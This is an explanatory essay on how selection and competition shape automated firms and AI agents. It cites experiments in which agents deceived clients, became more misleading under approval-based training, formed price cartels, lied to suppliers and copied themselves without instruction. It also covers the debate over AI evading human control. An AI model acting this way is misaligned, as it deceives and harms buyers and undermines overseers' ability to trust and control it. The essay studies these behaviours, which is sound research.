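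A machine-learning experiment that Gwern describes shows how much faster such a check can be. DeepMind researchers trained thirty AI players of a capture-the-flag video game. Each player learned from points it earned during matches, but it could collect many points and still lose. After each set of matches, the researchers replaced weak players with altered copies of strong ones, and the copies inherited the strong players' internal scoring. Scoring that didn't help teams win therefore tended to disappear. Thirty automated firms that copied the most profitable among them would correct their internal metrics in a similar way.

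### The breeder's rule

Animal breeders use a simple rule to predict how fast a characteristic will change:

change per generation = inheritance × advantage of the selected.

The advantage is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. Inheritance is the fraction of that gap that appears in the offspring, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Suppose that delivery firms answer an average of 50% of customers' messages within an hour, while the firms that open branches or attract imitators average 60%. If the new branches and imitators keep a fifth of that 10-point advantage, the next generation of firms averages 52%, compared with 60% if copying is perfect.

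Poor copying can also limit how far the average can rise. Under the rule, a copy falls back towards the current average, but a new branch may instead fall back towards the habits its staff learned elsewhere, say the original 50%. The first generation of copies still averages 52%. The firms selected next reach 62%, which is 12 points above the old habits, but their copies keep only a fifth of that difference and average 52.4%. Even if selected firms are always 10 points above the average, the average never passes 52.5%. If copies kept four-fifths of the difference, it would approach 90%. The example illustrates Yudkowsky's point, since with bad enough copying, centuries of selection achieve little more than the first round did.

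The size of the advantage depends on how much firms differ. If their results follow a bell curve and only the better half leave successors, the advantage is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of those results. Firms that all run on the same few AI models might behave much alike, in which case perfect copying would bring little advantage.

| Firms | Inheritance | Standard deviation | Change per generation | Length of generation | Change per year |
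|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run | 0.2 | 12.5 points | 2 points | 5 years | 0.4 points |
| Automated and varied | 1 | 12.5 points | 10 points | 3 months | 40 points |
| Automated and similar | 1 | 2.5 points | 2 points | 3 months | 8 points |

In this invented example, the similar automated firms change twenty times as fast per year as the human-run ones because their generations are shorter, though they change no more per generation.

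The changes in the last two rows could not continue for long unless new differences between firms kept appearing. When the better half of firms make exact copies of themselves, the standard deviation falls by about 40% in a single round. Eventually every firm is a copy of the best one, and selection stops. Yudkowsky discussed a proposal to use this effect as a safety measure for self-copying machines. If engineers encrypted the machines' instructions so that any error ruined the copy, every working copy would be exact and the machines would hardly evolve.

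### What automation would strengthen and weaken

A shortage of managers whom owners trusted helped protect badly managed firms in India. Exact copying of AI managers would remove that protection. An owner who trusted an AI manager could put copies of it in charge of a hundred plants, with the same instructions and records of what had worked.

However, copying the manager does not copy the whole firm. A restaurant's lease, licence and regular customers stay with the original. Rivals may be able to rent the same AI model but can't read the instructions its owner gave it. Inheritance might therefore be almost perfect among one owner's branches but poor between competitors.

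Cheap entry would strengthen selection if new firms tried different things. Luo's proof that blind selection can find the profit-maximising output depends on a steady stream of varied new firms, and automation could supply one. Exit might also follow profit more closely. If an AI system manages the business, the owner doesn't have to give up a salary elsewhere, and so has less reason to close a profitable business for a better job or to keep a failing one open because they love the work. But an automated firm with no wages to pay could also survive on very little revenue, so exit would not necessarily be faster.

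One drawback of short generations, not shown in the table, is that a firm's results over three months depend heavily on luck. Suppose that lasting differences between firms have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points of profit, while luck in any one quarter has a standard deviation of 9 points. Only about 5% of the leading firms' advantage in a quarter would then come from lasting differences, so someone who copied the most profitable firm every quarter would mostly be copying luck. Over five years, luck partly cancels out, and about half of the advantage would come from lasting differences.

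Exact copying makes it easier to tell whether a practice is better or just lucky. An owner with a hundred identical branches can average their results, and if luck affects each branch independently, about 83% of a practice's lead after one quarter reflects a real advantage. Human-run chains can't do this as well because their branches have different managers. Automation could therefore make selection more accurate as well as faster, though mainly for large owners and for results that show within a quarter.

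Lack of variety is the most obvious weakness. If every firm asks the same model how to price a sofa, they may all make the same mistake, and no rival will gain by avoiding it. Selection also reduces variety. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its simulation, where AI agents had to pay for the length of their answers, an average of 1.3 of the twenty founding lineages survived, compared with 6.7 when removal was random. Owners can restore variety by running many versions of a practice at once, which costs much less when the staff are software.

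AI managers might also learn so quickly that firms' growth and failure would have little effect on which practices spread. If every firm could adopt a rival's better pricing overnight, no firm would keep an advantage long enough to outgrow the others. The better pricing would still spread, but through changes inside firms, which the second term in Price's formula measures.

### Better metrics and worse products

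The owner of the Spanish app could run a hundred automated versions of it, each with its own internal metric and its own course. Every quarter, she would close the less profitable half and replace them with altered copies of the rest. Versions designed to increase minutes of use by licensing puzzle games would cost more and keep no more subscribers, so they would soon disappear, whereas a human-run company could make that mistake for years. Versions that slow the course down for people who are nearly fluent would earn more than those that don't, and after a few quarters most of the hundred would do so, without the owner or any AI manager having to decide to hold learners back.

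The same selection pressure has made minutes of use, or whatever has replaced them, a good predictor of profit. It has also made profit a worse guide to how much subscribers learn, because each round favoured firms that were slightly better at finding ways to earn money, and some of those ways relied on subscribers' mistakes. Gwern calls the outer check of bankruptcy uncheatable. That is roughly true for owners, but buyers can't rely on it, because a firm can stay solvent by misleading them.

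How much harm this does depends on how many generations pass before buyers find out. A bad phone charger fails within a month, so customers stop buying it before even an automated firm has copied itself. A bad smoke alarm may go unnoticed for ten years, which is two generations of the human-run firms in the table and forty of the automated ones. If cheap sensors gained 2 points per generation, they would by then have gained 4 points among human-run firms and 80 among automated ones. Once buyers found out, fast selection would work just as quickly against cheap sensors, but the bad alarms would already be installed in people's homes.

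Low entry costs make this worse by reducing the profit margin that gives the maker of a good alarm a reason to keep making good ones. A newcomer that can start for almost nothing will undercut it long before anyone knows which alarms work. Independent tests that age sensors quickly would help more than they would among human-run firms, because automated makers could respond to the results within a generation or two, though they would find any flaw in the tests just as fast.

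### Is AI domesticated?

In all these examples, people choose which firms to fund and buy from. A separate dispute concerns whether AI systems might come under selection that nobody controls.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three conditions for selection. He predicts that companies that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete cautious ones, and that systems that deceive people or resist removal will tend to outlast those that don't. He calls such traits selfish in a biological sense, meaning that they help a system spread at others' expense, whatever its motives.

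Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine* that this kind of evolution is closer to domestication. They accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that people with foresight decide which systems to build and sell, and can favour docile and obedient ones. Even ruthless competition between companies therefore need not produce selfish AI. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

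In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an article for Human Progress, Boudry uses control over reproduction as the test. Breeders decide which dogs mate and seldom breed those that attack people. House cats are only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026), which concerns AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from the open environment in which the systems operate. Boudry accepts this distinction in his Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He argues that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. His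 main disagreement with Müller and his co-authors is that he thinks they overstate how close the ecosystem scenario is.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding can itself go wrong, because people will have to judge complicated AI systems by their outward behaviour, which can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 jobs, a trial of 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of missing this. A thousand copies that each do a hundred jobs a day would then fail about ten times a day.

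Their second answer is that the conditions for an ecosystem scenario are already appearing. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities. Finally, they appeal to the precautionary principle. Since human society could collapse, they want governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

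The precautionary argument is a reason to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the danger is near. The copying experiments are better evidence, but only about one of the conditions. A copy must also keep obtaining electricity and computing power to make copies of its own. Boudry's description is more accurate for firms in 2026, because people own them and decide which to fund.

His optimism about domestication is harder to accept. Breeders control the reproduction of pugs completely, but by selecting for flat faces they have also produced many dogs that struggle to breathe, which they didn't want. Buyers and investors can likewise have full control over which automated firms multiply and still favour the wrong ones when they can't see a quality that matters.

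The line between the two scenarios may also be hard to find in practice. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both an AI model's abilities and the capacity of the whole system around it to evolve. An automated firm could cross the line gradually. At first its owner approves every new branch, then only the expensive ones, and eventually the firm rents its own computers and opens branches out of its own profits.

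### A legal form for AI-run companies

A company run by AI systems would need some legal standing, and a court would need to know whom to hold responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are. Like shareholders now, they would normally risk only the money they had put in.

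The A-corp proposal addresses the problem that AI systems have no fixed boundaries. One system may start seventeen copies of itself, hire models from other companies and shut them all down within an hour. In an A-corp, the AI manager would hold a secret digital key and use it to issue limited permissions to these copies and hired models. One copy might be allowed to inspect the accounts but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against a public register in a fraction of a second. The A-corp would be legally responsible for anything done with its key, even if an assistant had exceeded its authority.

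Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to become coherent, meaning that they pursue a stable set of goals. Every AI system needs computing power, which costs money. A manager that gives its key to a system with different goals may see the company's money spent on those goals, so it has a reason to be careful. Some managers will be careless anyway, and their companies will waste their assets, run out of money for computing and stop. The survivors will be those whose AI systems happen to work towards the same ends. The law could then influence these companies through fines and damages, since losing money would interfere with their goals.

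The need to pay for computing makes selection for coherence more plausible among A-corps than among human-run firms, whose owners can work unpaid for years. This selection still depends on how tight money is, and an A-corp with a patent or a wealthy owner could remain muddled for a long time, as badly run companies do now. Coherence also would not make a company useful, since one that single-mindedly sold bad smoke alarms would be as coherent as one that sold good ones.

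Limited liability also weakens the law's influence. Suppose an A-corp with assets of £10,000 has a 1% chance of causing £5 million of damage, and could prevent it by spending £1,000. The expected damage is £50,000, but the company can lose no more than its £10,000, so its own expected loss is only £100. A coherent company would not take the precaution. Arbel and colleagues point out that courts can already make owners pay if they put too little money into a company, and want judges to use that power freely with A-corps. Requiring a high minimum investment would also help, but it would make entry more expensive and so reduce the variety of firms.

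They doubt that voluntary use will be enough. A supplier can refuse to deal with an unregistered AI system, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had that choice. A dishonest system can also present false credentials. They therefore expect governments will eventually have to require registration for AI systems that act in public.

### How near firms are in 2026

The register does not exist yet, and important parts of the law still assume that humans manage firms. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human. The law may allow software more control over other kinds of business. Shawn Bayern, a legal scholar whom Arbel and colleagues cite, has argued that software can already control some legal entities through private agreements.

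The best-documented attempts to let AI manage a business are very small. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people moved the goods. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*, Claude sold metal cubes below cost, offered a discount to staff, who were nearly all of its customers, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In a second trial later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, though customers could still talk the shop into bad deals.

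Models have improved since then, so these mistakes are a poor guide to what an AI manager could do in late 2026. The shop is also weak evidence about selection, because its owner was willing to lose money to learn from it. A company that had to cover its costs would have closed the first version or replaced its manager.

Larger firms mostly use AI agents to do staff work under human managers. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% said so for any single function, such as marketing or IT. Use has grown since, but using agents to answer customers or write code for a human manager does not make a firm automated.

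Automation may change how firms inherit practices before it changes how they are managed. If two thousand companies use the same AI agent to handle complaints, they all acquire the same practice, and the supplier can change it at every company on the same day with one update. Selection on complaint handling then acts less on the companies than on the few suppliers they choose between. Those suppliers compete on what purchasing managers can see, such as the cost per complaint and how quickly the agent closes each one, but the managers can less easily tell whether the agent solved the customer's problem.

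## What happened when AI agents competed in experimental markets?

Researchers can build a small market of AI agents, run it for hours instead of decades, and read every agent's instructions afterwards. This lets them test whether competition on cost would favour agents that leave customers' problems unsolved. In most of these experiments, the goal is to benefit buyers or audiences, for example with a correct answer or an honest description. The exception is a simulated vending business, which scores each agent by how much money its owner has.

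### A market that paid for wrong answers

In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, twenty AI agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

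In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token it wrote (a short word or part of a longer one). An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model write a variation of that survivor's prompt. The agents could not plan for either market because they remembered nothing between rounds and never learned how payment worked, whether their answers were right, or that they could go bankrupt.

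In a third version there was no money at all, and two agents left at random each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost 500 units | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost 1 unit each | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

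Selection was harsh in both markets. In the first, where errors cost money, an agent that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units a round. In the second, where tokens cost money, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost an average of 209. Either agent would typically go bankrupt within about five rounds. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the first market, or no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. By the last round, the population in the first market had passed its threshold, but the population in the second was still losing money on average.

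The random-removal runs test whether rewriting prompts changes agents even without selection. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in these runs. The rise was not statistically significant, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect, and a model that rewrites a prompt may well add advice about working carefully. Rewriting could therefore explain about half of the improvement in the market that fined errors, although accuracy there still ended significantly higher than under random removal. Rewriting can't explain the fall to 10% in the token market, because any effect it had seems to have been to raise accuracy.

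Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though the market neither rewarded nor penalised it. The model multiplies large numbers by writing out the steps, so an agent that writes less tends to skip steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens written was 0.82. Biologists call these correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. For example, a farmer who keeps only the hens that eat least may end up with hens that lay fewer eggs. The surviving prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market told agents to double-check their calculations.

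In eight of the ten token runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. The wording of one early prompt could therefore shape a whole run, so Pilgrim and colleagues treat each run, rather than each agent, as one observation. Even so, every token run ended with lower accuracy than every run with fines for errors.

In the token market, buyers pay full price for wrong answers and never check them. Suppose that agents paid for tokens and that buyers checked some answers, fining an agent 500 units for each error they caught. Judging by the final populations, the terse agents save 283 tokens per answer but make 84 more errors per hundred answers. Buyers would have to check about two answers in three before the terse agents lost their advantage. If the fine were 5,000 units, checking one answer in fifteen would be enough. Pilgrim and colleagues' result therefore applies best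 to work that buyers can't or don't check. As a follow-up experiment, they suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on what an audience preferred. The training changed the models themselves, and no agent went bankrupt. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who chose between the two.

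El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning made the model more likely to write the message that most of the simulated audience had preferred. Text feedback did the same, and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on both messages. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't compare a pitch with the original product description. Another model, GPT-4o, separately checked whether the messages were true.

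According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But nobody in the simulation bought anything. The 6.3 is an excess win rate, meaning the number of percentage points above 50 that the trained model scored against its untrained version. The two figures also come from different training methods:

| Llama writing sales pitches | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
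|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% (a rise of 5.7%) |
| Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% (a rise of 14.0%) |

The abstract's election figures combine results from two models. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's gain came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric, so combining the models understated the rise in disinformation and overstated the rise in populism. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback, which won 57.5% of contests while disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of its posts.

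The evidence for the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is much weaker. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products and ran the checker three times. The checker flagged 18, 26 and 26 of Llama's pitches before training, and 28, 26 and 26 after training with text feedback. Most of the apparent rise therefore comes from the single low count of 18 before training.

El and Zou got better evidence when they repeated the experiment with a second audience, simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training with text feedback, and all three counts after training were higher than all three before. Across both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour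 fell slightly.

Llama's social media disinformation fell with both audiences and both training methods, even though its posts became more popular. In the main experiment, text feedback cut the rate from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training on approval can make a model less truthful, but whether it does depends on the model and the audience.

One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. Harmful cases like this arise because training encourages details the audience likes, whether true or invented. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the training signal did not depend on whether they did.

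Like the simulated audience, real people preferred pitches from the Llama trained with text feedback to pitches from the untrained version, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). If people had no preference, a result this far from half would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 repeats of the experiment. But this shows only that training made the pitches more persuasive. The checker found no misrepresentation in about 97% of the trained model's pitches, so most of its advantage must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing.

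### Bidders who rewrite their own instructions

Unlike Pilgrim's agents, those in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found out how they had done. Two agents bid for a contract, and each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timetable. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders told it. GPT-4o also played an auditor, which could read the private profiles and count false claims. After bidding, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions once.

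This single rewrite made agents much more successful across fifty scenarios and six models. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the Qwen model's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 52% to 68%. A client that believes deceptive claims may hire a firm that can't do the work.

Even before any agent had revised its instructions, the auditor found at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions, depending on the model, so competition seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to deceive. Strategies from agents that the researchers had steered towards deception also worked better in new scenarios. Across nine such scenarios, Qwen won every contest with a strategy of this kind, compared with 67% with one from an agent steered towards honesty.

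Agents steered towards honesty could still win often, and one model steered this way won every contest in the main test. But their honesty is doubtful. Two of the models deceived in fewer turns than agents without this steering, yet the auditor counted more distinct deceptive claims per session (more than five, compared with fewer than four). Ying and colleagues treat the higher count as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how well an honest bidder would do.

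They also describe deception as "evolutionarily stable", meaning that rival strategies can't displace it once a population has adopted it. Their experiment had one rewrite and no evolving population, so it can't establish that. They acknowledge that the simulation may also miss the effects of long-term reputation.

### Cartels among vending machines

Some agents can work out how to make money without any training on the results. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the office-shop trial, has a test called Vending-Bench that gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending business. The agent negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. In the competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

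Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in Vending-Bench Arena. Later results are mixed on whether misconduct is profitable. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* relays Sam Altman's account that GPT-5.5 won in April with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman cited Andon Labs, but he heads the company that makes GPT-5.5.

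A month later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the next Claude model behaved better but earned less, both alone and in the Arena. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that some of the old behaviour had returned. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

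In a round on 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models, because they competed under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The article also gave Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average when running a business alone.

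Breaking a cartel agreement can be profitable, as the earlier example of two firms competing on price shows. If both agree to charge a margin of £8, each earns £32. If one cuts its margin to £6 while the other keeps to the agreement, the first earns £36 and the second £16. Customers gain because they pay less than the cartel intended.

The Arena provides good evidence that agents can invent such tactics themselves, but weak evidence about which tactics succeed, because it has few rounds and the line-up of models keeps changing. Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was more honest, or because it was worse at planning stock. The Arena doesn't copy winners or remove losers, but companies could add that selection by choosing models from a ranking of bank balances. This would favour the highest earners even if they made their money by fixing prices.

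### When rivals' biases cancel out

Competition can also lead providers to give good advice even when each would prefer to give biased advice. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove this for a user who compares several AI systems and then chooses one. In their example, a doctor wants the best treatment for her patients, while each drug company that provides an AI system also wants to sell its own drugs.

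Suppose two drug companies, A and B, each offer a doctor a system that gives advice, and honest advice would give patients a benefit of 100. Each company's score is the benefit to patients plus its own gain in sales, and one company's gain in sales is the other's loss. The doctor is using A's system, which recommends A's drug too often. This reduces the benefit to 70 and shifts sales worth 20 from B to A, so A scores 90 and B scores 50. If B offered an honest system, the doctor would switch to it and both companies would score 100. A could also raise its score to 100 by making its own system honest.

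The argument works for any bias of this kind. The gains and losses in sales cancel out, so the two scores always add up to twice the benefit to patients. If the benefit is below 100, at least one company must score less than 100 and would do better by offering honest advice. Biased advice therefore can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which no company can gain by being the only one to change its system.

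The general theorem requires only that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes within a small distance ε of the user's own, apart from a constant, so the biases need not cancel exactly. In any equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider. If the user's results range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, she loses at most 0.04. More varied providers make the condition easier to meet. Using opinion polls, Collina and colleagues found that a weighted mix of several models' answers matched people's answers more closely than any single model did. This supports the condition, but it doesn't show that real companies compete as the theorem assumes.

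Competition does not cancel a bias that all providers share. Suppose both companies also make money from unnecessary scans, which reduce the benefit to patients to 90 but earn each company 20. Both then score 110, and neither wants to offer honest advice. In the model, a provider benefits from being the doctor's choice only through its influence on what she prescribes. A subscription fee could give one company a reason to offer honest advice.

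The theorem also assumes that the user can work out how well she would do with each system before she chooses. This removes the problem of hidden quality and largely explains why the result is much more hopeful than Pilgrim's, where buyers never check anything.

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated buyers somewhere in between. Ten users asked factual questions, learned whether each answer was correct, and gradually shifted towards the models that had served them well. Qwen3 was the most accurate of seven models on a standard test with the same questions. It received 52% of the questions in a market it was in from the start, and 36%, still the largest share, in another market it joined halfway through.

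Kim and colleagues emphasise that market shares differed from what the accuracy scores implied, and that a new model may struggle to enter a market with a dominant leader. Their evidence for the second claim is thin, because when DeepSeek V3.2 joined the market that Qwen3 dominated, it received 12% of questions, close to the 13% it would have had if shares were proportional to accuracy. When users checked every answer, the most accurate model got more than its proportional share, which is the more important result for buyers.

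With many users, the outcome also depends on whether providers can tailor their systems to each user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can do this with providers that must offer everyone the same system. Tailoring in effect makes providers compete separately for each user. Under a fairly weak condition on the providers' aims, every user then does about as well as they would with an aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share.

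Under the same condition, a market without tailoring can reach an equilibrium where no system provides any useful information. A drug company might withhold trial results from every doctor because a few would use them to switch patients to a rival's drug. Collina and colleagues show that a stronger condition, with some further assumptions, rules this out. It requires the aims of some providers to be close to a weighted sum of their users' aims. When they tested both conditions on survey data, the approximation errors were about 40% larger for the stronger one.

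The case for tailoring also depends on users being able to judge what they are getting. When a user can't, a provider that knows her well may know which mistakes she is likely to miss.

### When selection rewards good conduct

Selection does not always favour selfish agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had AI agents play a donor game, in which the recipient gains more from a gift than the giver loses. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe the study, in each of ten generations the top half of the agents survived and advised newcomers, who then devised their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

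The same selection rule had different effects on different models. All three models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. Vallinder and Hughes also could not rule out that the newcomers' own tendencies caused the changes. Pilgrim and colleagues tested that possibility using random removal.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a mathematical reason why selection can preserve good conduct even when it is seldom rewarded. In their model, every copy of an agent faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, one of the two options is rewarded for every copy, and only the copies that chose it reproduce.

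Suppose that 80% of generations reward the task. A single copy has the best chance of success if it always chooses the task, but if every copy does so, the whole population disappears the first time that conduct is rewarded. It has only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. A population that divides its copies between the two choices can avoid this. If each successful copy leaves two descendants, long-run growth is as follows:

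| Copies that choose the task | Growth per generation |
|---|---|
| 100% | Population dies out |
| 99% | −21% |
| 90% | +16% |
| 80% | +21% |
| 50% | 0% |

The population grows fastest when its copies are divided between choices in proportion to how often the environment rewards each one, for much the same reason that a gambler following the Kelly rule never stakes everything. If people never reward the task in some situation because finishing it would mean breaking an important rule, the fastest-growing population never chooses it there. But in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, any copy that stops to follow the rule slows the population's growth.

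Agents can learn these frequencies from experience. Suppose an agent has seen people reward conduct 900 times and the task 100 times, and so chooses the task 10% of the time. If it then enters an environment that rewards only the task, it will choose the task, and so break the rule, 18% of the time after only 100 more rewards and 50% of the time after 800. With ten times as much earlier experience, it would take 8,000 rewards to reach 50%. If the agent instead remembered only its last 200 rewards, it would take about 90.

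Brennan and colleagues therefore see a place for absolute prohibitions where a single violation would be disastrous, since later experience can't weaken them. But experience also can't correct a prohibition that is mistaken.

Choices match rewards exactly only if every copy that makes the wrong choice in a generation leaves no descendants. A firm that breaks a regulation usually pays a fine and keeps operating, so it has less reason to preserve good conduct that is rarely profitable. The model fits better where an owner could lose the licence for every branch over one violation. Brennan and colleagues also point out that an environment that rewards bad conduct will produce it just as effectively.

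### Selection, training and strategy

The changes in these experiments had three causes: selection, training and strategy. In Pilgrim's market, no agent altered its behaviour, but the population changed because some prompts left more copies than others. El and Zou's experiment had no bankruptcies or descendants, but training altered the model that wrote the messages. In the Arena, the agents devised their cartels during the simulated year, without retraining or replacement. Ying's bidders also relied on strategy, though each carried its conclusions into later contests by rewriting its instructions. Vallinder and Hughes's experiment combined selection with strategy, because newcomers took advice from the survivors and then made their own plans.

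Researchers can separate these causes by eliminating one at a time. Removing agents at random eliminates selection, leaving the effect of rewriting prompts in Pilgrim's experiment. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one isolates the effect of training. Hiding the payment rule prevents agents from planning around it, although a model may still have learned during its original training that businesses want profit.

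An automated retail chain could face all three causes at once. Its supplier might train the model on customer ratings, its owner might copy the prompts of the most profitable branches, and its AI managers might agree prices with rivals. A clear instruction not to fix prices could help prevent collusion, if the managers follow it. Instructions are less reliable against the effects of training, since some of El and Zou's models became more misleading despite being told to stay truthful. Selection may eliminate instructions altogether. If an owner told every agent in the token market to check its work, those that obeyed would write more, go bankrupt sooner and leave fewer copies of the instruction. The instruction would survive only if buyers paid more for right answers than for wrong ones.

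## Which sectors grow and which shrink when work is automated?

Competition determines which firms supply furniture or home care, but how much people spend on each depends on prices, incomes and tastes. Automation changes prices and incomes, so it can move spending and jobs between sectors. The sectors that become most productive often end up with a smaller share of both. Economists disagree about whether this would still happen if AI could do nearly all work.

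### Output, spending and jobs

A sector can produce more while taking a smaller share of spending and employing fewer people, as US manufacturing did between 1979 and 2024. Its output roughly doubled, but its workforce fell from about 19.5 million to fewer than 13 million, and its share of gross domestic product (GDP) fell from about a fifth to about a tenth. Imports caused some of the job losses, so automation is only part of the explanation.

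US health care spending, by contrast, grew from 5% of GDP in 1960 to nearly 18% in 2023, even though medicine improved greatly and many treatments became easier to provide.

### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained this pattern in 1967. If a factory doubles its output per worker, it can pay higher wages without raising its prices. A school nearby has to offer similar wages or its teachers will leave, but each teacher still takes one class at a time, so the cost per pupil goes up even if the teaching is no better or worse than before. Economists use the term "cost disease" for this rise in the relative price, and often the spending share, of sectors whose productivity grows slowly.

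Whether people also spend a larger *share* of their money on the slow sector depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a town of 100 workers spends equally on furniture and home care, with 50 workers making each. Labour is the only cost, and wages are the same everywhere. Furniture makers then become ten times as productive, so furniture costs a tenth as much relative to care. If the elasticity is σ, then

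furniture output relative to care rises by a factor of 10^σ

spending on furniture relative to care changes by a factor of 10^(σ − 1).

| Elasticity | Relative output of furniture | Furniture's share of spending and jobs | Furniture output | Care output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 17% | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 24% | 4.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 10 times | unchanged |
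| 2 | 100 times | 91% | 18 times | 0.2 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the town makes almost five times as much furniture with 24 workers as it did with 50. The other 26 move into care, so the town gets about 50% more care. With an elasticity of 2, people buy so much more furniture that most care workers become furniture makers.

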